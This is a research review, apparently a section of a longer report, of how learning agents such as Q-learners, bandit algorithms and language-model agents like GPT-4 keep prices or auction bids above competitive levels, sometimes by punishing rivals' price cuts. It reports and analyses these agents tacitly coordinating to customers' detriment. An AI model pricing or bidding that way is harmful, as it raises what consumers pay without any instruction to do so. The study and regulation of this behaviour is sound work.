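A good group outcome alone is not evidence that agents are using a strategy to sustain it. The hundred Q-learners repeatedly achieve better travel times than they would at equilibrium, and drivers stay on ordinary routes although a faster one is open. An investigator who saw only the travel times might suspect an agreement. But no driver can observe another, threaten it or respond to what it does, so a driver that always took the faster route would face no punishment. Pricing agents can likewise keep prices high without punishing price cuts.

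High regret wouldn't settle the question either. A driver on an ordinary route could have saved time by crossing the link, so it has high regret even though the group is doing well. The same is true of a member of a well-enforced cartel. But the driver, unlike the cartel member, could have had almost all of the gain it missed, because one more car on the link would hardly have changed anyone's journey.

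An outside coordinator can also improve the outcome. In Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan's *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a central program sent signals to Q-learners on the same Braess network. Without signals, the learners settled at an average travel time that was better than the equilibrium but short of the optimum. With 93 possible signals, the program brought them very close to the optimum. The program needed access to every driver's stored estimates, which a real traffic service wouldn't have. A modest improvement could come from such a program or from out-of-date estimates, and an investigator couldn't tell which from travel times alone.

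The traffic cycles resemble Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply and the undercutting starts again. In their paper on the traffic cycles, Carissimo and colleagues suggest that such cycles, combined with high average prices, would be evidence that the designers had colluded on their agents' settings, since self-interested designers would have chosen different ones. That inference assumes the designers tune their settings against each other. Firms that buy the same program and keep its default learning rate would also have matching settings, even if they had never been in contact.

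## How do pricing agents learn to punish a price cut?

The Q-learning sellers that Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 could react to each other, unlike the drivers in the last section. Each seller received both prices from the previous period before setting its next price, so a price cut in one period could change the rival's price in the next.

In the main experiment, two sellers have a cost of 1 per unit. Customers choose between them according to a logit formula, a standard model of choice among similar products:

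q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

Here q₁ is the share of potential customers who buy from seller 1, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a critique of the experiment, gives the competitive price in this market as 1.473, which earns each seller 0.223 a period, and the monopoly price as 1.925, which earns each 0.338.

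### When a threat can hold a price up

Suppose both sellers follow the unforgiving rule from the first section, with the monopoly price as the high price and the competitive price as the punishment. The most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns 0.412 for one period. A seller does better by not cutting if

π_cut − π_high ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (π_high − π_Nash)

The left side is the one-time gain from the cut, and the right side is the discounted value of the profit lost in every later period. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the sum of the discount weights, δ + δ² + δ³ + …. In this market the gain is 0.074 and the loss is 0.115 a period. With δ = 0.95, as in the experiment, the future loss is worth 19 × 0.115, or about 2.2, far more than is needed to deter the cut. The threat would deter it for any δ above about 0.39.

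Milder threats can work too. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) restates the general condition, which comes from the economist Dilip Abreu: no seller may gain more from a single deviation than it loses from the punishment that follows. The condition must also hold during a punishment, or the sellers would have no reason to carry it out.

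### What the sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues let each seller choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. With one period of memory there are 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each seller had 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price it could choose after each pair. A seller's chance of picking a price at random in period t was e^(−βt). In the setting the experimenters studied most closely, β was 0.000004, so a seller still chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million.

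They ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Runs lasted from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how slowly exploration faded. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β, and it was 0.85 in the closely studied setting.

The sellers rarely reached the monopoly price, and they coordinated in different ways. They settled on the same constant price in 28% of the runs and on two different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices ended up in cycles, mostly of two periods. In about half the runs, each seller's strategy was an exact best response to the other's at the prices they actually charged. Overall, sellers gave up only about 0.2% of their attainable profit.

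Two further experiments suggest that the sellers' ability to punish mattered. Sellers with no memory, which can't react to a price cut, priced almost competitively. Sellers with δ = 0.35, which heavily discount future profits, reached an index of only 0.16. That overstates the effect, because settling on the nearest available price above the competitive one would already give about 0.12.

Coordination weakened with more rivals but didn't end. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. With two sellers, it was 0.71 when one had a quarter of the other's cost. Coordination weakened most when one seller entered and left the market at random. The index fell below 0.60, and punishments became so mild that cutting the price was often profitable.

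### After a forced cut

To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters waited until a pair of sellers had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. Later researchers have refined this forced-deviation test. The table shows average prices from the experiment for pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, along with profits calculated from the demand formula.

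| Period | Forced seller's price | Rival's price | Forced seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 1.58 (forced) | 1.78 | 0.353 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.54 | about 0.25 |
| 3 to about 7 | climbing | climbing | recovering |
| Later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.322 |

The seller forced to cut its price gains 0.031 in the first period but loses about 0.07 in the second period alone. After the slow recovery, its total discounted profit is about 3% lower than if it had never cut. Cuts were not profitable in more than 95% of cases.

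A seller with one period of memory sets its price based on the last pair of prices, so it can't count five periods of punishment. Each pair of prices leads to the next. After prices of 1.58 and 1.78, both sellers charge about 1.55, then slightly more, and so on until they are back at 1.78. The seller that made the cut also keeps its price low in period 2, although its rival was still charging 1.78 in period 1. Calvano and colleagues read this as a sign that the seller had learned to anticipate the punishment.

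The table alone doesn't prove punishment, though. The best response to a price of 1.58 is about 1.52, so a rival that charges 1.54 is reacting no more harshly than a seller that considers only the current period would. Smaller cuts give better evidence. After a cut to just 1.74, the best response is about 1.59, yet both the rival and the seller that had made the cut dropped to about 1.54. Calvano and colleagues point out that one would expect this overshooting from a punishment, but not from a system that simply drifts back to its resting point.

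None of the sellers learned to punish a price cut forever, since an accidental cut during exploration would have left two such sellers stuck at low prices. In 92% of the runs, the sellers returned to their long-run prices from any pair of starting prices.

### How trial and error finds a punishment

With 225 states it is hard to see how such a strategy develops, so den Boer and colleagues studied the same market with only two prices, the competitive one (low) and the monopoly one (high). A strategy then specifies a price for each of four possible previous outcomes, which makes 16 strategies. Only three of these can form an equilibrium when both sellers use them. One is to always charge the low price, and another is the unforgiving rule. The third, called win-stay, lose-shift, is to charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise.

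Suppose both agents use win-stay, lose-shift and one cuts its price. That agent earns 0.368 instead of 0.338. In the next period both charge the low price and earn 0.223 each, and in the period after that both return to the high price. The agent that cut its price gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, so one period of punishment is enough to deter the cut.

Sellers can't learn to punish a price cut at the start. While the rival chooses at random, its next price doesn't depend on what a seller does now, so the low price is always better. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the unforgiving rule becomes an equilibrium only once the rate of random choice falls below 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift only below 29%. In their simulations, the rate passed these thresholds at about periods 6,600 and 12,300, and the strategies began to spread at around those times.

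After that, two sellers used to charging the low price reach the high price together only if both pick it at random in the same period. The chance of this was about 2% in period 12,300 and below 0.01% by period 40,000. Both must also come to prefer the high price at about the same time. If one seller switches first, it earns only 0.118 while its rival still charges the low price, and these low earnings reduce its estimate of the high price's value again.

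Of 1,000 simulated pairs, 41% ended with both agents using win-stay, lose-shift and 2.4% with both using the unforgiving rule. Another 3.6% always charged the low price. The remaining pairs, about 53%, settled on combinations of strategies that were not equilibria, although their prices could still be high. The share with punishing equilibria rose to about 55% when exploration faded more slowly and fell to 1% when it faded much faster.

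### Sellers who take turns, and electricity bidders

In both of these experiments the sellers set their prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, had Q-learning sellers move in turn, so that each responded to a price the other had already fixed. They could learn collusive equilibria when there were few prices to choose from, but as the number of prices grew they increasingly settled into asymmetric cycles that were still above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues object to this kind of set-up because software can change prices very quickly, and because a seller committed to its price for a while may be easier to coordinate with.

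Electricity generators face a harder problem, because they can't see each other's bids. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four generators on a small power grid. Each used a neural-network method, rather than a table of estimates, to learn how far to raise its bids above its cost. It observed its own output and profit, as well as the electricity price at every point on the grid. After the generators bid, the simulated operator bought the cheapest combination of power that the lines could carry.

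The study judged the learned behaviour by three criteria. The first is a forced-deviation test, in which one generator starts bidding for immediate profit and the others should bid lower for a while, then return to their earlier bids. For the second, the researchers retrained the agents with little memory and little weight on the future, which should make coordination harder to learn. The third is whether a generator could gain at first by deviating but end up earning less as all the generators kept best-responding to each other.

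Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose three of 18 simulated markets that looked suspicious and were stable enough to test. Two of them, both with low demand and limited line capacity, met all three criteria. The third, with medium demand, met none, although its prices were also above the competitive benchmark. The researchers attribute those prices to bottlenecks in the network, which give some generators market power without any coordination.

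The second criterion gave weaker support than that count suggests. The researchers had expected short-sighted agents to bid more competitively, but their bids didn't consistently fall, even though the punishment after a forced deviation disappeared. The high prices in the two low-demand markets therefore probably came partly from the network as well. The agents also weren't fully independent during training. They bid separately afterwards, but while they were training, the part of each program that evaluated its bids could use joint market information. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an alarm bell rather than conclusive evidence.

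### The dispute over the evidence

*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reports a replication of the original experiment in a different programming language, which again found profit gains of 70–90%. The dispute is about why the sellers earn these profits and whether real firms' software would do the same.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* summarises Abada and Lambin (2023) as arguing that imperfect exploration could produce seemingly collusive outcomes. A seller that has rarely tried a price cut may not have learned that it would be profitable. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin also criticised the use of one-period cuts to infer punishment.

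The 2020 paper contains some evidence against both points. Cuts that lasted five periods produced a similar pattern. Sellers that cared little about the future priced almost competitively, even though they had just as many estimates to learn, which suggests that poor exploration alone did not keep prices high. The result for sellers without memory is less informative, because they had only 15 estimates each and could explore far more thoroughly.

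Den Boer and colleagues report that prices became competitive when Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had sellers also calculate what they would have earned at the prices they didn't charge. A seller can then see the immediate gain from undercutting without trying it. The traffic cycles in the last section likewise disappeared when drivers updated their estimates for every route. This is a serious objection because a firm with a reasonable model of its demand can make such calculations.

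Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, which addressed the sellers that update one estimate at a time. They argued that these sellers explored mechanically in Asker and colleagues' version but at random in the earlier research, and that random exploration does lead to genuinely collusive strategies. An agent explores mechanically if, for example, its estimates all start very high, so each trial lowers one of them and the agent moves on to another price. The reply defends the original result for sellers that explore at random and learn only from the prices they charge. It doesn't show that sellers who calculate the profit from other prices would keep prices high.

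Den Boer and colleagues object that non-collusive strategies can also make a rival's price drop and gradually return, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the sellers learned a punishing equilibrium. Their two-price simulations support this, since fewer than half of the pairs reached such an equilibrium. But a strategy can punish price cuts without being an exact equilibrium. In the 15-price experiment, only about half the runs ended in an equilibrium, yet forced cuts almost always lost money. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sellers learned to deter cuts than that they learned fully optimal strategies.

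The training time is harder to defend. Training took an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the tested settings, which is about eight years with one price change every five minutes. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth less than 1% of the same profit today, so a firm would have no reason to wait for training to finish.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that learning was slow, but noted that profits begin to rise long before the strategies settle and that firms could train their software in simulations first. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing each trained seller with a new rival. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original time. Pretraining therefore shortens the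 wait, but with five-minute periods the original learning would take eight years, and a tenth of that is still most of a year.

The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. It adds that the sellers must all use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested in the paper outperformed Q-learning. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement. That inference is weaker if the firms bought the same program.

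By 2026, researchers can reproduce the high profits, and simulated sellers learn to react to price cuts in ways that make the cuts unprofitable. Researchers still disagree about whether to call these reactions a learned collusive strategy. Even Sivachandran and Paleja, whose method prevents collusion by removing punishment, treat it as a modelling assumption that Q-learners punish in this way. There is much less evidence that commercial pricing software would learn the same behaviour quickly enough to affect a real market. In the electricity study, agents using a more advanced learning method punished price cuts, but they trained for 100,000 rounds, which is more than 11 years of hourly auctions.

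## Can prices stay high when no agent punishes a cut?

Simulated sellers can learn to make price cuts unprofitable by retaliating, but in other settings prices stay high even though no agent retaliates. Some of these agents misjudge what they would earn at a lower price. Others don't make this mistake but still have no reason to cut.

### Estimates that go wrong together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied a game with the same structure as the two-price market. Alice and Bob each have $2 and decide whether to invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. With g = 1.8, Alice ends up with:

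| | Bob invests | Bob keeps his $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice invests** | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| **Alice keeps her $2** | 3.80 | 2.00 |

Keeping the money always earns Alice more, just as charging 4 earned a shop more on any single day. But both players do better if both invest than if both keep the money. Both investing corresponds to both shops charging 6.

Like the drivers, Alice and Bob are Q-learners without memory, but they pick at random in 10% of rounds. In simulations with a high g, they invested most of the time, with irregular interruptions.

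A simplified example shows why. Suppose both agents count only immediate payoffs and have a learning rate of 0.05. They have been investing for a while, but Alice occasionally kept her money and earned 3.80 each time. She now estimates a slightly higher payoff from keeping it than from investing.

| Round | Alice's estimates (invest, keep) | Bob's estimates (invest, keep) | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
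| 1 | 3.60, 3.61 | 3.60, 3.55 | Alice keeps, Bob invests |
| 2 | 3.60, 3.62 | 3.51, 3.55 | both keep |
| 3 | 3.60, 3.54 | 3.51, 3.47 | both invest |

Bob earns only 1.80 in round 1, so his estimate for investing falls and he switches to keeping too. In round 2 both earn 2.00, which lowers their estimates for keeping. Their estimates for investing come mostly from rounds in which both players invested, and they stay high because neither player is now investing and updating them. By round 3 both invest again.

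Bob has no record of what Alice did. He switched because his own payoff fell, but to an observer, round 2 would look like the one-round punishment that den Boer and colleagues found.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but each one's payoff depends on both actions, so the errors in their estimates become correlated. For agents that start with identical estimates, cooperation cannot last if the share of random choices is at least

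1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This is 67% for g = 1.8 and 18% for g = 1.2. With less exploration, the agents either settle on keeping their money or end up investing at least half the time, depending on their starting estimates.

Like the traffic cycles, coupling disappears if an agent updates all its estimates at the same speed. Coupling can affect more than prices. In a model of online advertising auctions, coupled bidders divided the keywords between them. The auctioneer could prevent this by giving bidders enough feedback after each auction.

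### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Pricing software often sets prices as if the seller had no competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate from best-selling Amazon products that only 2.4% of sellers used algorithms that took competitors' prices into account. They simulated two sellers that each observe only their own prices and profits. Each seller has no costs and sells 0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80.

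Suppose both sellers charge 0.40 and each earns 0.144. If one tries 0.60 alone, its sales fall from 0.36 to 0.18 and its profit falls to 0.108. But if both try 0.60 in the same period, each seller's sales fall only to 0.30 and its profit rises to 0.18. A seller that ignores its rival would attribute the higher profit to its own price. When the two sellers' experiments coincide often enough, both underestimate how many customers they would lose by charging more.

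Their experiments can coincide without any contact between them. Both sellers use a standard bandit method that picks the price with the highest value of

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the current period and n is the number of times the seller has tried that price. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. The rule involves no randomness except to break ties, so two sellers with identical records choose the same price.

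Hansen and colleagues proved that, in a market with two prices and no random variation in demand, the sellers' prices match from the third period on. Each seller tries both prices in the first two periods. Whichever order each uses, they end up with identical records, so they then choose the same prices. Radios with identical records kept colliding for the same reason. The sellers sometimes return to the low price, but they do so together, so they mostly record what it earns when both charge it. The share of periods at the low price shrinks towards zero.

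Random variation in demand makes the records differ. In simulations with 91 prices and two million periods, the median price was 0.47 when demand was noisiest and 0.75 when it was steadiest. The two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the steadiest.

When the sellers instead picked a random price in 1% of periods, the price stayed near 0.41 at every noise level. Random experiments didn't restore competition between Alice and Bob, though. One difference is that these sellers averaged all their past results, while Alice and Bob gave recent rounds more weight.

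Hansen and colleagues also looked for this pattern in price data for 830 Amazon products. Where demand was steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews, the two top sellers' prices were more closely correlated and higher relative to other sellers' prices. Software that tracks competitors doesn't seem to explain the correlations, since the median was 0.14 where both sellers appeared to use it and 0.54 where neither did. But the researchers couldn't observe costs, and shared costs would also make prices move together.

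### Keeping the same partner

Two learners can become coupled only if they keep meeting, and a marketplace can control whether they do by deciding which sellers face each other. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, September 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this condition.

The experiment used Calvano and colleagues' market with a finer set of 33 prices. Four agents traded in sixteen two-seller markets for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs each agent kept one partner throughout, and in the other half the program re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds. The experimenters also varied whether agents could see their rival's last price and whether they could send messages. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-learning table set its price.

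Arslan and colleagues registered their main hypotheses and analysis before these runs. In the primary test, keeping the same partner raised the profit index by 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.35. The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. This difference is averaged over training, so it partly reflects how quickly prices rose.

Another registered test, of whether keeping a partner also strengthened punishment beyond a rival's ordinary best response, was inconclusive. In a third, the experimenters paired trained agents with agents other than their usual partners, and the index fell by 0.18. The trained agents may have adapted to their usual partners, or they may just do worse against any new agent.

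The result for hidden prices comes from a breakdown that the researchers did not register:

| Same partner minus changing partners | Registered in advance | Difference in profit index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions, average over training | yes | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Rival's price hidden, average over training | no | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Rival's price hidden, end of training | no | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.62 |
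| Rival's price visible, end of training | no | 0.15 | −0.13 to 0.46 |

An agent that can't see its rival's price can't punish a cut, so punishment cannot explain why prices rose in that case. The agents hadn't found out that undercutting would pay. In 80% of the tests on pairs of agents that had stayed together, a cut of four price steps was immediately profitable and the rival did nothing.

Further unregistered runs lasted a million rounds. With hidden prices, the index averaged 0.65 for agents with a constant partner and 0.06 for agents with changing partners. With visible prices, the averages were 0.86 and 0.79. So agents that could see their rivals' prices eventually learned to price high even if their partners kept changing.

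The evidence that coupling caused the effect is mixed. Arslan and colleagues settled on this explanation after reading four of their five blocks of runs, then wrote down predictions before each further test or analysis. As they predicted, the effect vanished when there were only two agents, because re-pairing always produced the same pair. For sellers that updated all their estimates, the effect was slightly negative and close to zero. But of their fifteen predictions, only seven were right about the direction of the result, one was partly right, four failed, and three could not be scored.

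A different explanation fits many of the same results. A seller with several partners may learn the best response to their average behaviour, which is more competitive than a single steady partner's. In runs with a plain Q-learner, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 compared with constant re-pairing, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05. Both explanations fit this result.

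In an exploratory extension, untrained language models set the prices using a written record of their own past rounds. When that record left out the rival's price, two models from the Qwen2.5 family earned more with a constant partner, by 0.38 and 0.55 on the index. A repeat with the smaller model gave a gain of 0.44. Models from two other families set high prices with any partner. These runs don't rule out punishment, because an agent could have worked out its rival's price from its own sales.

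### Traders that give up on large orders

Learning can go wrong in a similar way in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator profits by buying below that value or selling above it, but large orders push the price towards the value and leave less profit for everyone. The speculators therefore earn more if they all place smaller orders, much as the shops earned more by keeping their prices up. Each speculator is a Q-learner that observes the previous price and the asset's previous and current values.

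In some markets, the traders learned a form of punishment that economists call a price-trigger strategy. They placed small orders as long as the last price had responded only moderately to the asset's value. After a strong response, they all traded aggressively for a while, then went back to small orders. One trader's large order could therefore set off a period of costly competition, even though nobody could see who had placed it.

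It works only if the price reveals enough about the speculators' orders. That requires little noise trading (orders unrelated to the asset's value) and many investors who respond to the price but not to news.

With more noise, the price-trigger strategy broke down, yet profits stayed above the competitive level in a wide range of markets. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 7, but luck adds or subtracts 20 for the large order and 10 for the small one. If bad luck pushes a trader's estimate for large orders below 7, it switches to small orders and stops updating its estimate for large ones, so the error remains.

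A trader that overestimates the profit from large orders after good luck keeps placing them, which brings its estimate back down, so the error doesn't last as it can after bad luck. Profits from small orders also vary less, so a bad run with them is less likely to send the trader back to large ones. If all the traders learn this way, they all end up placing small orders without any threat of punishment.

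Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger strategy "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". In their theoretical model, an outcome based on the bias exists under every combination of market conditions, whereas the price-trigger strategy works only when prices are informative.

### High prices without a mistake

Calvano and colleagues argue that, without a scheme of rewards and punishments, high prices come from a failure to optimise. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. In its model, two sellers have no costs, and every customer buys from the cheaper one at any price up to 1. Competition would push the price almost to 0.

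One seller uses a no-regret learner, an algorithm that over time earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The learner observes the rival's pricing, so it can calculate what every other price would have earned. The other seller draws its price from a fixed distribution every round, whatever its rival charges, so it cannot threaten to punish a price cut.

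Suppose the random seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. A learner that charges p is cheaper with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. The learner does best by charging 0.50, which earns it 0.25 on average. The random seller undercuts that price half the time, at an average price of 0.25, so it earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay an average of 0.375, far above the competitive price.

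The random seller can do better by charging high prices more often. Suppose it charges more than p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns about p × 0.37/p = 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the highest price the learner's best choice. When the learner charges close to 1, the random seller undercuts it most of the time and also earns about 0.37, so customers pay about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found similar prices numerically, averaging more than two-thirds of the monopoly price.

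If the learner also has no calibrated regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms. The learner is already making its best response to the random seller's fixed price distribution. If the random seller undercut it every time, the learner would lower its own price too. This deters a cut, but it isn't punishment, because the learner is only making its best response.

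*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that a test for calibrated regret would still catch the random seller. In hindsight, the random seller would have earned 0.97 a round by always charging 0.97 against a learner that charges 0.98. The two sellers therefore cannot both pass the test while prices stay high. As with the well-enforced cartel, though, the seller could never actually have earned that hindsight profit.

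The result also depends on the two sellers using different algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices become competitive if both use common no-regret methods that respond to the rival's average past behaviour. Their proof doesn't show that this happens quickly, because its time bound grows as k^(3k) for k possible prices, which is about 10^78 for 20 prices.

### Rules that follow a rival's price

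Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that simple programmed rules can raise prices without any learning if they react to rivals automatically. In the toy market from the first section, two competing shops would each charge 4 and earn 32 a day. Suppose one shop installs software that instantly keeps its price 0.50 below its rival's.

If the slower shop charges p, the faster shop charges p − 0.50, so the slower shop sells 12 − 2p + (p − 0.50) = 11.5 − p units. Its most profitable price is 5.75, and the faster shop then charges 5.25. The slower shop earns about 33 and the faster shop about 38. The profit index is therefore 0.89, even though the faster shop always undercuts the slower one. If the faster shop's software matched the slower shop's price instead, the slower shop would choose 6, the monopoly price.

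Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* reports that the fastest of the large online retailers studied could change prices within an hour, appeared to respond automatically to rivals, and charged less than slower ones. The toy market produces the same pattern, so a retailer that seems to compete hard may be helping to keep prices up.

Brown and MacKay describe these prices as a competitive equilibrium, but whether the rule involves punishment is less clear. In the toy market, the faster shop lowers its price by the full amount of any cut by its rival, whereas its best response would be to lower it by a quarter as much. The larger response makes the cut unprofitable, so the rule fits the definition of punishment even though it only keeps a fixed price gap. Brookings describes the slower retailer as facing a threat.

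### Does the word "collusion" fit?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the trading study's use of the word "collusion". He argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet by the study's own account its traders have no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about ordinary language, but his definition would also exclude the price-trigger strategy, which economists have long called collusion. The 1984 paper by Green and Porter that introduced this form of collusion has "noncooperative collusion" in its title.

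Economists who define collusion as requiring punishment would count the price-trigger traders as collusive but not those that had given up on large orders, while Dou and colleagues call both collusive. Arslan and colleagues use the narrower definition and say their agents with hidden prices are not colluding in the economic sense. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, likewise treat high prices from competing algorithms as a harm to consumers separate from collusion. The distinction matters in practice because a ban on punishing rivals would do nothing about agents that can't see their rivals.

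Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of collusion. Their two sellers both profit from high prices, and neither can gain by changing its algorithm, so the high prices are hard to dismiss as the result of bad software that a firm would soon replace.

The case for the wider definition is weaker when the high price comes from a mistake, because either seller could gain by correcting it. But Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified" by continuing to use software that ignores their rivals. A firm that knows this and keeps the software is no longer making an innocent mistake, even if it has never contacted a competitor.

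## Do language-model agents coordinate on prices without being told to?

A firm that wants software to set its prices can now instruct a language model in plain English instead of training a learner from scratch. The model has already learned a good deal about markets from its training text. Its parameters stay fixed while it sets prices, but it adapts by using a record of past prices and profits, along with notes it wrote earlier. Unlike a Q-learner, it also writes down reasons for its prices.

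In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. Two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, each set one seller's price for 300 periods. Each agent received its unit cost, a ceiling on what customers would pay, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. Neither was given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and they could not exchange messages. If prices changed every five minutes, 300 periods would take 25 hours, compared with about eight years for the Q-learners.

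The researchers chose GPT-4 because, of the five models they tested as the sole seller in a market, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price. In a further test, it found that price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

### Two prompts that differ in a few phrases

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore different strategies. Neither mentions coordination. The "profit prompt" adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "sales prompt" allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

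Each prompt was run 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the sales prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit index was about 0.55. The profit prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and to total profits close to a monopoly's.

The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information. All 20 new agents given each prompt answered yes when asked whether pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The reminder seems to have changed which considerations the agents acted on.

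Fish and colleagues then changed the sales prompt to add that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. This should have made price cuts more attractive, but the average price was 1.69 again. The agents were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their plans, perhaps because the new sentence drew their attention to the future.

Wording had a similar effect in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Two agents valued the item equally, so competition should have pushed their bids up to that value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids bring higher profits if they win, and 0.6% when told that higher bids are more likely to win. The auctioneer therefore collected about 77% of the value in the first case and 99% in the second.

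Both reminders are true, and a firm could include either in a prompt without thinking about collusion. The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to consider testing how the wording of their prompts affects the results.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans to find out why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit prompt.

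A model's stated reasons may not determine its price, so the researchers tested whether they affect it. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039, in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are 0.45 apart. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but this can't explain why prices rose in one test and fell in the other.

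The evidence that agents actually punished price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices:

| Prompt | Effect of own previous price | Effect of rival's previous price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Sales prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |

With the profit prompt, if the rival cuts its price by 0.10 for one period, the agent's price falls to about 0.010 below its usual level in the next period, then 0.005 and 0.002 below it in the following two. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme. But a competitive seller that only best-responds would immediately lower its price by 0.029 to 0.044, so these agents reacted less on average. The average could hide a few harsh reactions, though Tran and Yu's audit found that most prompted models do not punish.

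Prices could stay high without any punishment if both agents predict that a price cut would start a price war and neither tests that prediction. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model may predict that a price cut would be costly before it has ever tried one.

### More sellers, and sellers that differ

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same demand formula to test whether coordination survives when sellers differ. Their main agent was a freely available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They wrote a discount factor into each prompt, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing ten times and repeated some pairings five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

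| Pair of sellers | Average price, 32-billion model | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, one can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models. But with GPT-5-mini, even sellers that differed charged more than the monopoly price of 1.92, so their customers gained little.

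The explicit discount factor had a large effect, unlike the sentence about preferring earlier profits. A seller that prefers earlier profits can still value later ones highly, whereas a factor of 0 makes later profits worthless. But GPT-5-mini did not follow this instruction well. When both short-sighted sellers charge 1.05, either could more than triple its immediate profit by raising its price to about 1.33.

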